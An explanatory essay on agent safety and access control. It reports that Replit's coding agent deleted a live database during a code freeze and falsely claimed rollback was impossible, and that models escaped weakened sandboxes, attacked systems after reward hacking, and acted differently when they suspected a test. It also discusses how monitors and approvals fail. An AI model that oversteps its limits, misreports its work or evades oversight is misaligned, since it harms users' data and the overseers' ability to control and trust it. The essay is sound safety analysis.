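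Vetting requires different skills from machine learning, such as checking identities and judging whether a laboratory does the work it describes. An approved employee may still misuse the access, or a thief may take over the account, while a small laboratory or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Paddo reports that the biology programme accepts only organisations in the United States, which excludes most of the world's biologists whatever their intentions. In June, Anthropic could not establish which of its existing users were foreign nationals.

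When Anthropic can't check who a user is, it sometimes relies on indirect evidence, as it does in the rule on source code. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This evidence is imperfect, because the source code of much important software is public and some defenders have to examine compiled programs.

Anthropic also sells the model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a business customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer benefits from the model's full ability in cybersecurity but can't ask it for anything else. This works for a job that a company can define in advance. But a biologist who hasn't yet chosen the next experiment needs to ask the model questions directly, so Anthropic has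 to decide whether to trust the biologist.

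## Replit's coding agent and the deleted database

Anthropic uses vetting programmes to decide which people may use a model's full abilities. A company that lets an agent work on its systems must also decide what the agent may do there. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Unlike in EchoLeak, no outsider had planted an instruction.

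### The freeze and the deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying *vibe coding*, in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about using Replit. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype he had built in a few hours. By 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although he had spent over $600 in extra charges on one project in three and a half days.

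The next day Lemkin complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports. It then deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, even though he had declared a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. According to Fortune (2025), when he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and violated an instruction to wait for human approval.

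This confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model generates an explanation of its actions the way it generates any other text, and an apology is a likely continuation after an angry question. The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known then what he has since learned about AI tools.

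Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". According to Dhaka Stream, he added that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, which made changes less likely but did not block them.

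### What Replit changed

Masad announced three product-level measures. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live app's production database, improve rollback, and add a planning-only mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

Replit originally used one database for both development and production, according to Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. This made changes simple, but a mistake made while building an app could damage its customers' data. Replit first offered separate databases as a trial for new apps. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though the user can still edit it by hand.

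The agent can still delete production data in one indirect way. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent had deleted the column of phone numbers from the development copy and the user published without noticing, the live phone numbers would presumably disappear too. A conventional program transfers the changes, not a language model, so the result is predictable. But the program also applies mistaken changes, so the user needs to check them before publishing.

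### One deletion request and six safeguards

Suppose a search for executives returns nothing, and the agent wrongly concludes that the table is broken. It issues a command to delete all 1,206 records and build the table again. Six ordinary engineering measures would each affect what happens next:

1. *Separate environments.* The agent works on a copy filled with test data, so the command empties the copy and customers notice nothing. This fails if the agent finds the live database's password among the project's files.
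2. *Least privilege.* Each account gets only the permissions its task requires. The agent's account can read live records but not delete them, so the database rejects the command, whatever the agent has concluded about the table.
3. *Reversible actions.* The software saves a snapshot before any large deletion, or hides the records for 30 days before erasing them. The user can then undo the command, losing only what customers entered after the snapshot. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots as well.
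4. *Approval.* The software holds the command until the user agrees to it. The software should also write the request, stating that the command will delete 1,206 live records, because the agent might describe the same command as repairing a table.
5. *Logs.* A separate program records every command, the account that issued it and the number of records affected. This doesn't save the data, but the user can find out what happened without asking the agent.
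6. *A stop control.* One switch cancels the agent's running commands and withdraws its permission to make changes. Deleting 1,206 records takes a moment, so the switch would probably come too late for this command. If the user had turned it on beforehand, it would have been a real freeze.

The first two measures should come first because they prevent the loss even if no one notices the error. Snapshots can undo many of the remaining mistakes, but they can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so a company most needs approval for those actions.

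Companies are nevertheless giving agents wider permissions to make them more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. An agent with a 1% chance of ruining $100 worth of work has an expected loss of $1, while a better agent with a 0.1% chance of causing a $100,000 outage has an expected loss of $100.

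### When people stop reading the requests

Approval works only if the person reads the request, and people are less likely to read requests that come often, as with CaMeL's policies. Cross (2026) mentions research on this *approval fatigue* in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. If by then the user reads only one request in ten, about 90% of the harmful ones get through, and anyone reading the log could think a person had checked them.

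One remedy is to ask less often, which the first three safeguards make possible. Another is to let a classifier decide, as in Anthropic's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run and also helps protect the company's browser agent. According to Cross, such monitors blocked 96% to 100% of cases where an agent had misused something outside its permitted area, in replays of recorded tests.

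Boredom does not make a classifier less reliable, but these figures probably overstate how well it works. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a block by trying something else. Anthropic also used the same tests to tune auto mode, so the classifier may do worse in unfamiliar situations.

A classifier can also monitor for rare events, so that people need to step in only when it detects one. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of its own test environments. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A false alarm there interrupts one test, but in a customer's project it might leave a long job half finished.

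### Can training stop an agent from overstepping?

Limits and classifiers don't change the model's weights, so the agent's tendency to overstep remains. Anthropic measures this tendency by running agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts the files and networks they can reach. In one test, the company weakened the sandbox to see whether a model would use credentials or files from outside it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that across more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used them 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used them 3.1% of the time.

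*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second test, which distinguishes looking outside the sandbox from misusing what is there. Siren gives a model a routine software task in one of 26 weakened sandboxes and places something useful, such as a password, just outside. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first so that the test can't affect real systems.

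Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. But they used what they found in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

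Training probably explains part of the improvement. O'Rahilly told WIRED that Anthropic had added training on respecting such boundaries to both the example answers and some of the reinforcement learning, and that this "could be a driving factor" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving*, 2026). Anthropic did not isolate the effect of this training.

Training can also create the problem, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If a task is impossible without breaking a rule, or the scoring program is easy to fool, the high-scoring attempts are the ones in which the model cheated. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

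To see what such flaws do, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not go as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating makes overstepping worse, and that removing the flawed tasks should help. But a model trained only on sound tasks might still overstep, and Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause.

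Anthropic's researchers also found that each model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the system prompt described the sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed something the model had not been given. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure made little difference, but removing text that gave the model broad authority, or told it to search thoroughly, lowered how often models did this by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models.

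Lemkin had also given his agent an explicit rule, but the agent broke it. Newer models may follow rules better, but the researchers' rules also told the model what else it could do when it got stuck. A separate tool for reporting problems also lowered the rate, by 7 to 33 points. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models still reached outside the sandbox in up to 3.7% of scenarios. Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall", but the test used sandboxes with deliberate holes. A sound sandbox would have stopped the attempts to get out whether or not the model followed the rules.

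### Unintended actions on real websites

The sandbox tests were simulations, but Claude has also overstepped on the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and said the cases it found had minimal impact.

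An earlier incident was more serious. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to find a piece of data in a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The exercise rewarded persistence in getting past obstacles, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent that edits spreadsheets would behave.

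Mythos 5.2 came out after these reports, so they do not contradict its better results. But Anthropic didn't rely on retraining alone. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models for cybersecurity to seal their sandboxes, monitor each run, and write boundaries as instructions. If a prompt wrongly tells a model that it has no internet access, the model may mistake a real website for part of the simulation, whereas an instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

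### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, also makes the sandbox results harder to interpret. A model might respect a boundary only when it recognises a test, just as a person may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often remark that they may be in an evaluation and speculate about its purpose.

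Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, rather than only considering the possibility. It found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

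The objection matters because the same test score can be consistent with very different rates of overstepping when the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model oversteps in 3.1% of scenarios overall. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% whether or not it suspects a test. But if the model never oversteps when it suspects a test, the rate in the other scenarios is higher. It is about 5% if the model suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, and 31% if it suspects one in 90%. These percentages come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. Knowing how often the model suspects a test does not show whether suspicion changes its behavior.

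To find out, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model's good scores may depend more on recognising the test than the older model's do.

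Researchers can also change the model's internal activity directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a method for finding activity associated with test awareness in open models and strengthening or weakening it. Removing the awareness during training may be harder. In one experiment discussed in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers filtered out training examples in which the model mentioned being tested, but such mentions still increased during training.

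A model that knows it is being tested does not always look safer than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score, and telling it a false purpose for the test lowered its score. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

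O'Rahilly likewise told WIRED that Claude seems to behave more responsibly when it thinks a situation is real. But that can't fully explain the summer's incidents, because when Anthropic edited a transcript from one of them to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

The effect can go either way, so developers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to their results. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use directly, without having to guess what a model believes. This works best for situations that occur often. Cases where an agent is about to delete a customer's database during a freeze are probably too rare in the records to give a reliable rate.
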